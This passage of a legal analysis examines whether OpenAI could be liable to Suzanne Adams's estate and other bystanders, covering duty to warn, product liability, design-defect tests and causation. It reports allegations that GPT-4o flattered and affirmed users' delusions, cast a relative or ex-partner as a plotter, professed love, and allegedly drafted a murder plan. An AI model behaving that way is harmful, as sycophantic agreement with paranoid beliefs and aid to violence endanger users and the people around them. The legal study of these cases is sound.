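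The estate would also have trouble showing that OpenAI could have predicted the killing, because Soelberg's public chats contain the poisoning story but no talk of killing his mother. A psychiatrist who heard that story would probably ask whether he had thought about hurting her. But under section 43.92, the psychiatrist would not be liable for failing to warn her unless Soelberg had communicated a threat. A threat in the unpublished logs would make the estate's case much stronger.

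The estate would still have to prove that OpenAI knew of the threat or should have known. In *Tarasoff*, the therapist, Moore, heard the threat from Poddar himself. If ChatGPT received a threat and no employee read it, OpenAI can say that nobody there knew. The estate would reply that the company should have been looking for threats, but *Tarasoff* measures therapists against the standards of an established profession, and chatbot companies had no comparable standards in August 2025.

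Adams fits the remaining element well, because a reviewer who had seen the poisoning exchange would have known at once who was at risk.

### What a warning would have involved

If the logs do contain a threat, OpenAI would have needed a system to flag the conversation, an employee to read it and a way to find the house in order to act on it. Soelberg's payment details, if he gave any, might have included an address.

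Contacting Adams directly could have made things worse, because her son might have taken a call from ChatGPT's maker as proof of the plot. *Tarasoff* allows less direct steps, such as telling a relative who lived elsewhere or calling the local police.

Connecticut lets police take a person to a hospital for an emergency examination if they have reasonable cause to believe that the person has a psychiatric disability, is dangerous and needs immediate care. Officers who had the chat log might have taken Soelberg to a hospital, or they might have found him calm and left, as the campus police did with Poddar.

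Federal privacy law also makes it easier to warn the police than the person in danger. The Stored Communications Act restricts what some online services may reveal about their users' messages. It lets them give messages to a government body in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but it has no matching exception for giving them to a private person. Whether the Act covers conversations with a chatbot is unsettled. Even if it does, OpenAI could probably have told Adams that she might be in danger without passing on what her son had written.

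### Later suits by bystanders

Other bystanders and their relatives have since sued OpenAI, and some of them have much better evidence of what the company knew.

| | Identifiable victim | Did staff know? | ChatGPT's alleged contribution | What OpenAI could have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes, the user's mother | Not known | Treated her as part of a plot | Change the replies, end the conversations, call police if staff saw a threat |
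| Tumbler Ridge | No individual publicly named | Yes, they closed the account | Violent conversations; plaintiffs claim it aided the attack | Call police, detect the second account |
| Florida State | A campus, not a person | Allegedly no human review | Encouragement and practical information | Refuse, send the chats to a reviewer |
| *Doe* | Yes, she reported herself as the target | Yes, they restored the account and received her report | Reports portraying her as an abuser | Keep the account closed, warn her |
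| North Carolina | Yes, the user's husband | Not known | Delusions about him and a murder plan | Refuse, call police |

The Tumbler Ridge suits provide the clearest example of OpenAI staff knowing about a possible threat. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that one suit alleges OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account without telling the police. She opened another, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

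Seven families sued in April 2026, and on 2 September students, teachers and others who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The September plaintiffs also allege that the company's global affairs team, under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that Lehane was involved or that public relations played any part. Sam Altman has apologized for not alerting the police. OpenAI accepts that it found the account worrying enough to close.

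If these facts are right, OpenAI was already flagging accounts for violence and having people review them two months before Soelberg killed Adams, his mother, in August 2025. It could not easily say that human review was impractical at the time. The facts don't establish whether its system would have flagged Soelberg.

In *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), staff knew about the danger and the victim had identified herself, according to Edelson PC's complaint. The complaint describes the user as a 53-year-old entrepreneur who became convinced that he had found a cure for sleep apnea. GPT-4o allegedly rated him "a level 10 in sanity" and told him that powerful people were watching him. After Jane Doe ended their relationship, he used GPT-4o to write dozens of mock psychological reports about her, and he sent such reports to other people to humiliate her. One report gave him an integrity score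 of 96 percent and her 26 percent.

Doe alleges that in August 2025 OpenAI's automated system closed a user's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. A safety team member reviewed the closure, called it a mistake and restored his access, although the chats allegedly named people he was stalking. On 13 November Doe told OpenAI that the user was stalking her and that ChatGPT was feeding his delusions. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", promised to act and did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial.

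*Doe* closely resembles the Adams suit in its account of the model's role. Both plaintiffs describe a man whose delusions GPT-4o confirmed and a woman close to him whom it portrayed as an enemy. Doe has no direct access to the chat logs, but she has the reports the man in her case sent her and some of his emails with OpenAI. She is also alive to describe what she told the company, while Adams apparently never knew there was anything to report.

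The Florida State University plaintiffs say that ChatGPT gave more practical help, but they have less evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Vandana Joshi alleges that Phoenix Ikner, a student, had hundreds of chats with ChatGPT before the April 2025 attack that killed her husband, Tiru Chabba, and another man. The chats covered his loneliness and depression, past school shootings, weapons and the campus. ChatGPT suggested a therapist. Joshi argues that the messages together would have alerted "any thinking human", but says that ChatGPT sent none of them for human review, even on the day of the shooting.

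Elizabeth Mall, a bystander injured by the gunfire, sued in July 2026. Another survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August, according to Sutton (2026), *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. A general threat to a campus would not identify a victim under *Thompson*. The lack of an identified victim is a weaker objection to a duty to call the police, who can protect a building without knowing whom an attacker would shoot.

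Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports on a suit filed in November 2026, which alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce. ChatGPT then allegedly wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and escape punishment. Anyone who read that exchange would have known who was in danger and why. Soelberg's public chats also show delusions about an identifiable relative, but they don't contain a plan.

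The Tumbler Ridge and *Doe* plaintiffs can say that OpenAI recognized a danger, so they have less need to argue that it should have predicted one. They still have to establish a special relationship, since the campus police in *Tarasoff* had also been warned and were held to have no duty to warn without one. That may be why the Tumbler Ridge families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack, a claim that treats the company as a participant.

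### Negligent entrustment and negligent undertaking

Two other theories could avoid the relationship problem. One is negligent entrustment, which covers lending something dangerous, such as a car, to someone unfit to use it. The plaintiff has to show that the supplier knew or should have known the person was unfit, and that the unfitness was a substantial factor in the harm.

The facts in *Doe* suit its first claim, negligent entrustment. OpenAI had allegedly taken ChatGPT away from a dangerous user and then given it back, which looks more like handing car keys to a dangerous driver than like failing to rescue a stranger. He also used ChatGPT to harass Doe. Joshi has a harder case because, by her own account, nobody at OpenAI had reviewed Ikner's chats, so she would have to prove that the company should have known about him.

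Adams's estate would face a further objection if it added this claim. The rule mostly concerns physical objects, such as a car that a careless driver injures someone with, and Soelberg did not kill his mother with ChatGPT. The estate would have to argue that he was unfit to use the chatbot because he believed what it told him, and that this belief led to the killing. A court could accept that argument, but it would be stretching the rule.

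California courts follow the *Restatement* on negligent undertaking, under which a person who agrees to provide a service needed to protect others must use reasonable care. Someone who fails to do so is liable for physical injury if the carelessness increased the risk, if they had taken over a duty that someone else owed to the victim, or if the victim or the person receiving the service relied on the service.

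Joshi argues that the OpenAI Foundation took on such a task by committing to develop AI safely for "all of humanity". This mission statement is probably too vague, because it does not identify any service that the Foundation promised to perform. It would also be difficult to show that anyone on the campus relied on it.

OpenAI's alleged promise to Jane Doe is much more specific. Undertaking is not among the six claims listed on the front of her complaint, but she could argue that the company agreed to deal with her report and that she relied on its answer. She would need evidence that, without that answer, she would have protected herself another way, such as by going to court sooner.

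The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI took on a protective task when its staff reviewed the account. The company would answer that the victims knew nothing about the review and were no worse off than if nobody had looked. That answer may be legally sound, but it has the unattractive consequence that a company that never checks for dangerous users would be safer from this claim than one that checks and makes a bad decision.

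### OpenAI's motions to dismiss

In its September 2026 motion to dismiss one of the Florida State suits, OpenAI argued both that it could not have known the gunman's plan and that it had no duty to warn, according to Law360's summary. OpenAI's knowledge might not matter if it had no duty. If it had one, the plaintiffs would still need to show that an employee knew of the plan or that a reasonable company would have found it in the logs.

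Joshi anticipates the argument about knowledge in her complaint, saying that OpenAI had Ikner's messages and should have built ChatGPT to connect them and pass them to a person. This is partly a design claim, so it does not depend entirely on a duty to warn. In October, a widow suing over the shooting told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

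A Florida ruling would not bind the judge in the Adams suit, and its reasoning might not fit California law. Florida's Supreme Court held in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992) that a defendant owes a duty when its conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk. Foreseeability matters more there than in California, where courts applying *Brown* first decide whether the defendant created the risk or had a special relationship. A win for the Florida plaintiffs would therefore help Adams's estate less than a loss would hurt it.

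Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI filed dozens of motions in September arguing that courts in British Columbia should decide the claims. The company says the witnesses and records are there, and that the suits raise questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. If the judge agrees, California courts may not hear the case most likely to test what duty a chatbot company has after its own staff have seen a threat.

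British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI caused the thirty new suits by leaving mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). He said the province intended to join the litigation if doing so would not hinder the families. As of early December 2026, neither the Florida court nor the court handling the Tumbler Ridge suits appears to have ruled on OpenAI's motions.

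### When OpenAI calls the police

OpenAI described its referral policy in a post on 26 August 2025, about three weeks after Adams's death. The description appears in Elizabeth Mall's complaint, *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). When the company detected users planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to a small team that could ban accounts. If reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement". It did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

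By April 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's wording had changed from "may refer" to a firmer statement that it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Bond was still quoting that statement in September.

Adams could not have relied on either version. The newer one probably would not have covered her son anyway, since nothing in his public chats suggests that violence was imminent. Adams's estate can argue that the threshold is too high for deluded users, who may turn violent without announcing a plan. But a lower threshold would also cover many people who are only frightened or angry.

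Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the problem is leaving such decisions to the companies. He favors requiring them to report violent threats. Unlike a jury deciding one case after a death, a statute could set a threshold for reporting and protect companies that report in good faith, as section 43.92 does for therapists who give a warning.

### Privacy, false alarms and scale

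The court in *Tarasoff* weighed a patient's confidentiality against another person's life and decided that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay". It also said that therapists should not routinely reveal threats, because patients make many and carry out few, and that any disclosure had to be necessary and discreet. OpenAI can accept this reasoning and still argue that the balance is different for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

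The following example shows how false alarms build up. The number of weekly users comes from the coordination petition, and all the rates are assumed for illustration.

| Step | People per week | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Users of ChatGPT | 700 million | Petition, for August 2025 |
| Users whose chats reveal a planned attack | 70 | Assumed: 1 in 10 million |
| Of those, how many the system flags | 63 | Assumed: 90% |
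| Harmless users the system flags | 70,000 | Assumed: 1 in 10,000 |
| Dangerous users whom reviewers report to police | 57 | Assumed: reviewers recognize 90% |
| Harmless users whom reviewers report to police | 700 | Assumed: reviewers clear 99% |

Even with an automated system this accurate, only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct, because harmless users vastly outnumber dangerous ones. With human review, the police would receive about 757 reports a week, and one in 13 would concern a dangerous person. If reviewers cleared only 90 percent of the false alarms, the police would get about 7,000 mistaken reports a week, and roughly one report in 124 would be right. In either case, the company would miss 13 dangerous users.

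OpenAI could probably afford the reviewers. At 20 minutes per flag, also an assumed figure, the work would require about 580 full-time reviewers. *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* puts the company's value at $852 billion in March 2026.

The harder burden to justify falls on the 700 harmless people a week, or about 36,000 a year, whom police might visit because of something they typed. Some would be novelists, and others abuse victims describing what they wished they could do. Others would be mentally ill, and a police visit can be dangerous for them, as Alexander Taylor's death showed. People who learned that OpenAI reports ChatGPT users might also stop confiding in the chatbot, including some whom it could have persuaded to get help.

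These numbers are a good reason not to require a police report whenever a user sounds paranoid. They do not excuse OpenAI if its staff read a specific threat and did nothing, because most false alarms would have been screened out by then. Under both *Tarasoff* and section 43.92, the duty arises at roughly that point. The Tumbler Ridge and *Doe* plaintiffs may be able to show that OpenAI's staff read such a threat. Adams's estate cannot show this without the company's review records for Soelberg's account.

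Less drastic steps require less certainty about the danger. ChatGPT could have refused to agree that Adams was spying on her son without OpenAI having to identify her, reveal his messages or predict a killing. The estate therefore has a much stronger case if it argues that ChatGPT should have answered Soelberg differently than if it argues that OpenAI should have called the police.

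## Whether ChatGPT was a defective product that harmed a bystander

The argument that ChatGPT should have answered Stein-Erik Soelberg differently is a complaint about both ChatGPT's design and OpenAI's care. Under strict product liability, Suzanne Adams's estate can make that argument without proving that OpenAI owed her a duty of care or was careless. This would avoid the dispute over *Brown*, but the estate would first have to persuade a court that ChatGPT is a product.

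### Strict liability to people who never used the product

The California Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (Peters, 1969). Sandra Elmore's Rambler station wagon had done only 2,751 miles when a driver behind her saw sparks underneath it. The Rambler swerved across the road and hit a vehicle belonging to Anna Waters, who had neither bought nor used the Rambler. Both women sued the manufacturer and the dealer. The trial judge ended the case before the jury could decide it, but the Supreme Court reversed and held that Waters, like Elmore, could claim under strict liability.

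Justice Peters wrote that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than users, because buyers can at least inspect a car and choose a reputable maker, while bystanders usually cannot. This reasoning fits Adams well, because she could not test ChatGPT, change its settings or cancel her son's account. But Peters was writing about reasonably foreseeable injuries to bystanders, so the evidence about what OpenAI could foresee still matters.

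*Elmore* may also help the estate prove a defect. The plaintiffs' expert in that case could not say which part had fallen from the car, but the court held that jurors could infer a defect from the sparks, a gouge in the road and the way the car moved. Adams's estate may likewise be unable to say exactly why GPT-4o produced the reply about the printer. But a part falling off a nearly new car is plainly a fault, whereas OpenAI can dispute whether ChatGPT's replies were faulty.

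A plaintiff suing in strict liability must still prove causation. In *Modisette*, the court rejected the negligence claims because Apple owed no duty, and it rejected the strict liability claims because it thought the link between the phone's design and the crash was too weak. Elmore's case establishes that a bystander can sue, but Elmore did not choose to hit Waters, so the case does not resolve how a deliberate killing affects the claim.

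Strict liability can extend to other companies that helped bring a product to market, which matters for the claim against Microsoft. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who used Character.AI's chatbot, the judge let a similar claim proceed against Google. According to Rinkerman, the boy's mother had alleged that Google supplied technology and took a substantial part in building it into the chatbot. Adams's estate says Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o. Approval alone seems a weaker basis for liability than helping to build the model, so evidence of Microsoft's technical role would strengthen the estate's claim.

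### Product, service or expression

OpenAI has two ways to argue that ChatGPT is not a product. It can say that it provides a service, as a doctor or a telephone company does. It can also say that the alleged harm came from words and ideas, to which strict liability generally does not apply.

The leading decision on whether words can be a product is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people sued the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* after relying on it to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both had become critically ill and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that a book's physical form is a product but its ideas are not. The court feared that strict liability for ideas would discourage authors and publishers from sharing them.

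The same court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, like a compass. It suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to do what its designers intended. Soelberg used ChatGPT partly as a tool, for example to "decode" receipts and assess his sanity. But the comment about software was an aside in a case about a book. OpenAI can also reply that ChatGPT's output is text, which Soelberg read and believed as the mushroom hunters believed their book.

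*Garcia* is more favorable to the estate. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, accepted that ideas and expression are not products, but she treated Character.AI's app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app itself. What the chatbot wrote might have harmed the boy, but his mother alleged that design defects had made those conversations possible. Conway declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

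Two of the decisions Conway discussed involved people hurt by someone else's use of software. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Lyft driver hit the plaintiff, and a Florida judge treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in it. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), by contrast, a mother alleged that the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to attack her son, and a federal judge in Connecticut dismissed her product claim because the alleged harm came from the game's expressive content.

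*Wilson* is a serious problem for Adams's estate, particularly if Connecticut law governs. It also concerned a user's violence towards someone else, and the judge decided it before either side had gathered much evidence. The estate can distinguish it on causation, much as it can distinguish *James*, because the game made no accusations about the boy. This distinction helps less with whether ChatGPT is a product, because an accusation is also expression.

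Courts have also disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts two decisions from 2023. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms*, a California trial judge dismissed a design claim because Facebook was more like a service than a product. In the federal social media litigation, the judge examined each challenged feature separately instead of classifying whole platforms. Judge Kuhl rejected individual users' strict liability claims when she let their negligence claims continue.

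In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and failing to warn a young user. Plaintiffs can therefore win a case about software design without calling the software a product. The verdict helps Adams's estate less than it helps users, because if its strict liability claim fails, the estate has to prove that OpenAI owed a duty to someone who did not use its service.

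OpenAI's descriptions of ChatGPT may be some evidence of whether it is a product. In the coordinated California cases, OpenAI calls it a "software-based service", while the complaint in *Joshi* relies on places where the company has called it a product. In October 2026, OpenAI told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT cannot be a product, "much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. These labels shouldn't decide the matter, since companies use "product" and "service" loosely. The reasons for strict liability apply quite well to ChatGPT, because OpenAI distributes it to a mass market, controls its design and can spread the cost of injuries among its customers.

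If a judge follows the feature-by-feature approach, the estate could target memory and automatic cut-offs, which look like product features, but it may be hard to show that either one led to Adams's death. The alleged accusations against her have a much clearer link to the killing but look much more like expression. The estate's best course is probably to attack the training and instructions that allegedly made GPT-4o confirm whatever a frightened user suspected, and to argue that this tendency is a design choice, whatever the subject of the conversation.

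Congress could settle part of the question. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, describes AI systems as products in its findings. Product status would help plaintiffs, but those bringing a design claim under the bill would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which California's strict liability law does not require.

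### The two tests of a defective design

If ChatGPT is a product, jurors would decide whether its design was defective under *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (Tobriner, 1978). Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on a slope when his load seemed to tip. He jumped clear and falling lumber hit him. He said the loader should have had stabilizing arms, seat belts and a roll bar. The California Supreme Court ordered a new trial and set out two ways to prove a design defect:

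1. Under the consumer expectations test, the plaintiff proves that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone used it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
2. Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury. The maker is then liable unless it proves that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks.

A plaintiff in California can prove a design defect under either of two tests, one based on consumer expectations and the other on weighing the product's risks against its usefulness. Many courts outside California found consumer expectations too vague for design cases and turned to the risk test, which Clune (2024) describes as close to negligence. California's version of the risk test is easier on plaintiffs than ordinary negligence because the maker has to justify its design.

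The first test refers to an ordinary consumer, and Adams was not a consumer of ChatGPT. Jurors would therefore ask what an ordinary user expects, including about other people's safety. Adams's own expectations do not matter. Soelberg's estate already frames the test this way and, according to Hagens Berman, counts the user's relatives among the people at risk.

Measuring a bystander's safety by what users expect carries some risk. People may get used to a product that is pleasant for them and dangerous to others, and by 2025 many users knew that chatbots flatter. Tobriner dealt with a similar problem by holding that a design can be defective even if it meets consumers' expectations. He also wrote that a maker's reasonable precautions do not protect it if the design proves unsafe for "consumers, users, or bystanders". So the estate can still use the risk-benefit test if jurors decide that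 ChatGPT was as safe as users expected.

OpenAI will probably argue that a language model is too complicated for the first test. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited that test to cases where everyday experience tells people how safely a product should perform. Honda made a similar argument in *McCabe v. American Honda Motor Co* (2002), after a driver claimed that her air bag had failed to open in a head-on collision. The appeals court let her case continue because people can have reasonable expectations about how an air bag should perform without understanding how it works. Likewise, people don't need to know how GPT-4o works to judge whether it should tell a frightened man that his mother's printer is spying on him.

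### The alleged defects and the alternatives

Under the second test, jurors consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and how it would have affected the product and its users. In the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, Robin Feldman, a professor at UC Law San Francisco, says she expects courts to weigh an alleged defect against the effect of fixing it. The two estates' allegations cover five main features, and fixing some would burden other people much more than fixing others.

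An alternative design would have to do more than restore the rule on false premises that OpenAI allegedly dropped. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT first confirmed his suspicions and later suggested new delusions on its own. In the exchange about the printer, he allegedly gave it no premise to reject. A complete fix would therefore also stop ChatGPT from volunteering accusations, though novelists and people with unusual but correct suspicions would sometimes get worse answers. OpenAI adopted something similar in October 2025, when it changed its written rules to say that the model should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress.

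The coordination petition granted by the Superior Court of California describes ChatGPT's memory as having "stockpiled intimate personal details". OpenAI could have turned memory off by default, but all users would then have to repeat themselves. It could also have prevented ChatGPT from carrying an unproven accusation into later conversations, which would affect far fewer people but be harder to build. Users could already turn memory off, and parental controls that OpenAI launched in September 2025 let parents do so for teenagers. Neither control would have helped much in Soelberg's case, because he was 56 and liked being remembered.

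The complaint about memory also conflicts with the complaint that OpenAI missed a pattern of psychosis. A system that retains nothing from past conversations cannot detect that a user has become more paranoid over several months. The estates could answer that OpenAI might keep a record for safety checks without letting the model use it to elaborate on a delusion, but that would further reduce users' privacy.

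**Emotional bonding.** ChatGPT allegedly told Soelberg that it loved him. In a conversation that appears in Hagens Berman's *Lyons v. Open AI Foundation*, it called him "my brother in the Light" and told him he noticed what 998 people in a thousand would miss. OpenAI could have trained it not to profess love or claim a spiritual bond, and could have interrupted very long sessions. According to Tech Justice Law Project, another plaintiff, Allan Brooks, spent more than 300 hours with ChatGPT in 21 days, or over 14 hours a day. He came to believe he had discovered a groundbreaking mathematical theory.

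A chatbot's warmth has value to lonely people, and many users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. The company brought it back for paying customers within days and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. OpenAI had announced reminders to take breaks on 4 August 2025, about the time of the killing, and it later added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. But in October 2025 Sam Altman promised a version with more of the personality people had liked in GPT-4o. A jury could reasonably find that friendliness benefits users and still object to a chatbot telling a delusional man that it loves him.

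**Failing to detect psychosis.** The alternative is a system that looks for signs of delusion across many messages and changes how ChatGPT responds. The Raines compare this to OpenAI's blocking of requests for copyrighted material, as Bloomberg Government reported. But delusions are harder to recognize than song lyrics, because a user's story about a relative spying on them may be true.

Detection also achieves little if the next step fails, as it allegedly did in *Doe* when a human reviewer restored the flagged account. In another case, Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing their suicidal son to a human, but that no human took over (McGuireWoods, 2025). In September 2025 OpenAI said it would begin sending some sensitive conversations to models that spend longer reasoning. A false alarm then means only a slower or more cautious answer for the user,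 which is much easier to justify than a visit from the police.

Soelberg's estate says ChatGPT should have automatically ended conversations that endangered a named person. Ending a chat is technically easy. In February 2023 Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, to five exchanges per session because long conversations could confuse it. Deciding which chats to end is much harder, because somebody afraid of a violent husband also names a person and describes a danger, and cutting her off could leave her without help. If ChatGPT had ended the conversation, Soelberg might have started a new chat, switched to another chatbot or taken the interruption as part of the plot he believed in.

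Cutting off a user's account is more drastic, but a court has already required it to protect someone other than the user. In *Doe*, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI in April 2026 to keep the alleged stalker's account suspended until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was temporary and came after the woman had reported him, so it offers little guidance on whether ChatGPT should cut people off automatically. The changes OpenAI announced in 2025 mostly concerned how ChatGPT replies, and none would automatically end a conversation because a user had turned against a relative.

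National Law Review raises the difficulty of proving that any of these alternative designs would have led to a different reply. No programmer wrote the reply about the printer, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that developers cannot say precisely why a model produces one word rather than another. OpenAI can argue that this makes proof impossible. But developers can change a model's general behavior without understanding each answer, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic update. The uncertainty may even hurt OpenAI, because under *Barker* the maker has to prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks.

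### One feature weighed: confirming suspicions about a particular person

The estate's strongest design claim is probably that GPT-4o was too ready to agree that somebody close to the user was plotting against him. The alternative would be for ChatGPT to say that it cannot know this, offer ordinary explanations and suggest a way to check. Each side would need evidence on the factors in *Barker*:

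| Factor | Evidence the estate would need | Evidence OpenAI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Adams's death and other attacks on people whom users suspected | Little to dispute |
| Likelihood | Logs showing how often GPT-4o confirmed such suspicions, and what followed | Proof that violence was very rare and no more common than among similar people who did not use it |
| Feasibility | The old rule on false premises, and tests of GPT-4o with that rule restored | Failed experiments, or proof that the rule did not work in long conversations |
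| Financial cost | Engineers' estimates, and the cost of later changes | Proof that retraining or extra checks were expensive |
| Effect on users | Tests showing that cautious replies still help people with real problems | Cases where caution led users to ignore a real danger |

In an October 2025 post, OpenAI published a result that is useful for judging feasibility. Clinicians compared replies in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, and found 39 percent fewer unsatisfactory replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The estate would argue that this proves a safer design was possible. OpenAI could answer that GPT-5 was a newer model and that many unsatisfactory replies remained. The timing also matters, because California's jury instruction concerns whether an alternative was feasible when the company made the product. That date is hard to fix for software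 that OpenAI kept changing, but the old rule on false premises, if it existed, would avoid the problem because it predates the killing.

Nobody has published the numbers needed to complete the comparison, so the figures here are assumptions for illustration. Suppose two million people a year tell ChatGPT that someone close to them is secretly acting against them, and 200,000 of them are deluded. If confirmation from ChatGPT leads one in 20,000 of those deluded users to seriously injure or kill the person they suspect, there would be ten victims a year. A more cautious design that prevented half of these attacks would spare five people a year.

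If the cautious design gave a less helpful answer to five percent of the other 1.8 million people, it would affect 90,000 of them, or 18,000 for each victim saved. Most jurors would probably accept that if the only harm were annoyance. But if one in 10,000 of those 90,000 people ignored a real danger because of the answer and were seriously harmed, the cautious design would injure nine people to save five.

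The result therefore depends heavily on whether ChatGPT denies a suspicion outright or only says that it cannot know. OpenAI would have to show that even the second answer did more harm than good, which seems difficult. OpenAI also holds the conversations that could be used to estimate the real numbers.

OpenAI would be unwise to rely on the lack of data and offer no evidence. In the California Court of Appeal's *Pietrone v. American Honda Motor Co* (1987), the trial judge sent a design claim to the jury before the plaintiff had presented her evidence of alternative designs, and Honda still put on no defense. Under *Barker*, a plaintiff who has connected the design to the injury does not have to prove that a better design existed. Adams's estate would still want to present an alternative, since jurors are more likely to blame a design if they can see what should have replaced it.

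### Failure to warn

Jane Doe, who like Adams was not the user, claims both failure to warn and defective design in her complaint, filed by Edelson PC. Jurors may judge a design with hindsight, but liability for a missing warning depends on what OpenAI knew or could have known at the time. Adams's estate must also show that a warning would have made a difference.

As the user, Soelberg is the obvious person to warn. OpenAI already told users that ChatGPT could make mistakes, but that is much less specific than a warning that it might reinforce delusions or turn a user against his family. A general notice would probably have had little effect on a man who trusted ChatGPT more than the people around him. A warning might have been more effective when he asked ChatGPT for a clinical evaluation, because he seems to have had some doubt then. ChatGPT could have told him that it could not assess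 his sanity and often agreed with users who were wrong.

A warning to Adams might have been more useful, and OpenAI could have published one for relatives without knowing her name. Makers of antidepressants similarly use leaflets to ask families to watch for sudden changes in a patient's behavior. OpenAI could have advised people living with a heavy user to look out for talk of secret missions or plots, and to seek help if that user grew suspicious of them.

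*Garcia* gives some support to a claim based on warning a relative. Megan Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway found that sufficient at the pleading stage. But Adams lacked the authority over a 56-year-old man that Garcia had over her 14-year-old son. Adams's estate would have to argue that she would have moved out, called a doctor or asked other relatives for help. Soelberg's estate says the family did not know of the danger, which leaves open what they would have done if they had known.

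If Connecticut's product liability statute applies, a warning must be designed to reach the person best able to take or recommend precautions, and the plaintiff must prove that an adequate warning would have prevented the harm. The first requirement helps the estate argue that OpenAI should have warned families as well as users. The second is hard to meet because Adams, who might have acted on a warning, is dead. The best evidence that she would have heeded one would be any messages in which she worried about her son's use of ChatGPT or asked someone what to do about him.

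## Whether the chatbot caused the killing

Even if ChatGPT was defective, OpenAI is liable for Suzanne Adams's death only if the defect helped cause it. Courts divide causation into two parts, factual and legal. To prove factual causation, her estate has to show that she would not have died if OpenAI had done nothing wrong. Legal causation depends on whether OpenAI should be liable for a death that Stein-Erik Soelberg caused deliberately. On that part, OpenAI has to prove that the killing was a superseding cause, a later act so independent or extraordinary that it relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability.

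### California's test of factual causation

California jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The Supreme Court of California made that wording standard in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). Damechie Mitchell, a 12-year-old who could not swim, drowned in a lake on an outing with a friend's family. The jury found the family negligent but decided that its negligence was not a "proximate cause" of his death. The court rejected the instruction containing that phrase because jurors might think it meant the cause nearest in time or place. The nearest cause of Adams's death was her son's attack, so the old wording would have favored OpenAI.

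The Judicial Council of California's current jury instruction, *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), says that a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. A companion instruction for negligence claims, *CACI No. 431. Causation*, adds that a defendant cannot escape responsibility just because another "person, condition, or event" also contributed. OpenAI therefore does not win merely by proving that Soelberg was ill and chose to kill.

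OpenAI wins if the same harm would have occurred without its conduct. California makes an exception when two independent causes were each enough to produce the harm. Adams's estate probably cannot use the exception, because it alleges that ChatGPT acted on Soelberg's existing illness, which would make the two causes dependent on each other.

"Conduct" here means the wrongful conduct, such as a careless decision or a product defect. Jurors would compare what happened with what would have happened if OpenAI had designed ChatGPT properly, not if ChatGPT had never existed. Soelberg's estate alleges that neither death would have occurred but for his "relationship" with ChatGPT, according to Courthouse News. Even if that is true, it might not be enough, because he might have become attached to a well-designed chatbot too. Both estates need to show that the deaths would not have occurred without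 the alleged flattery, agreement and accusations.

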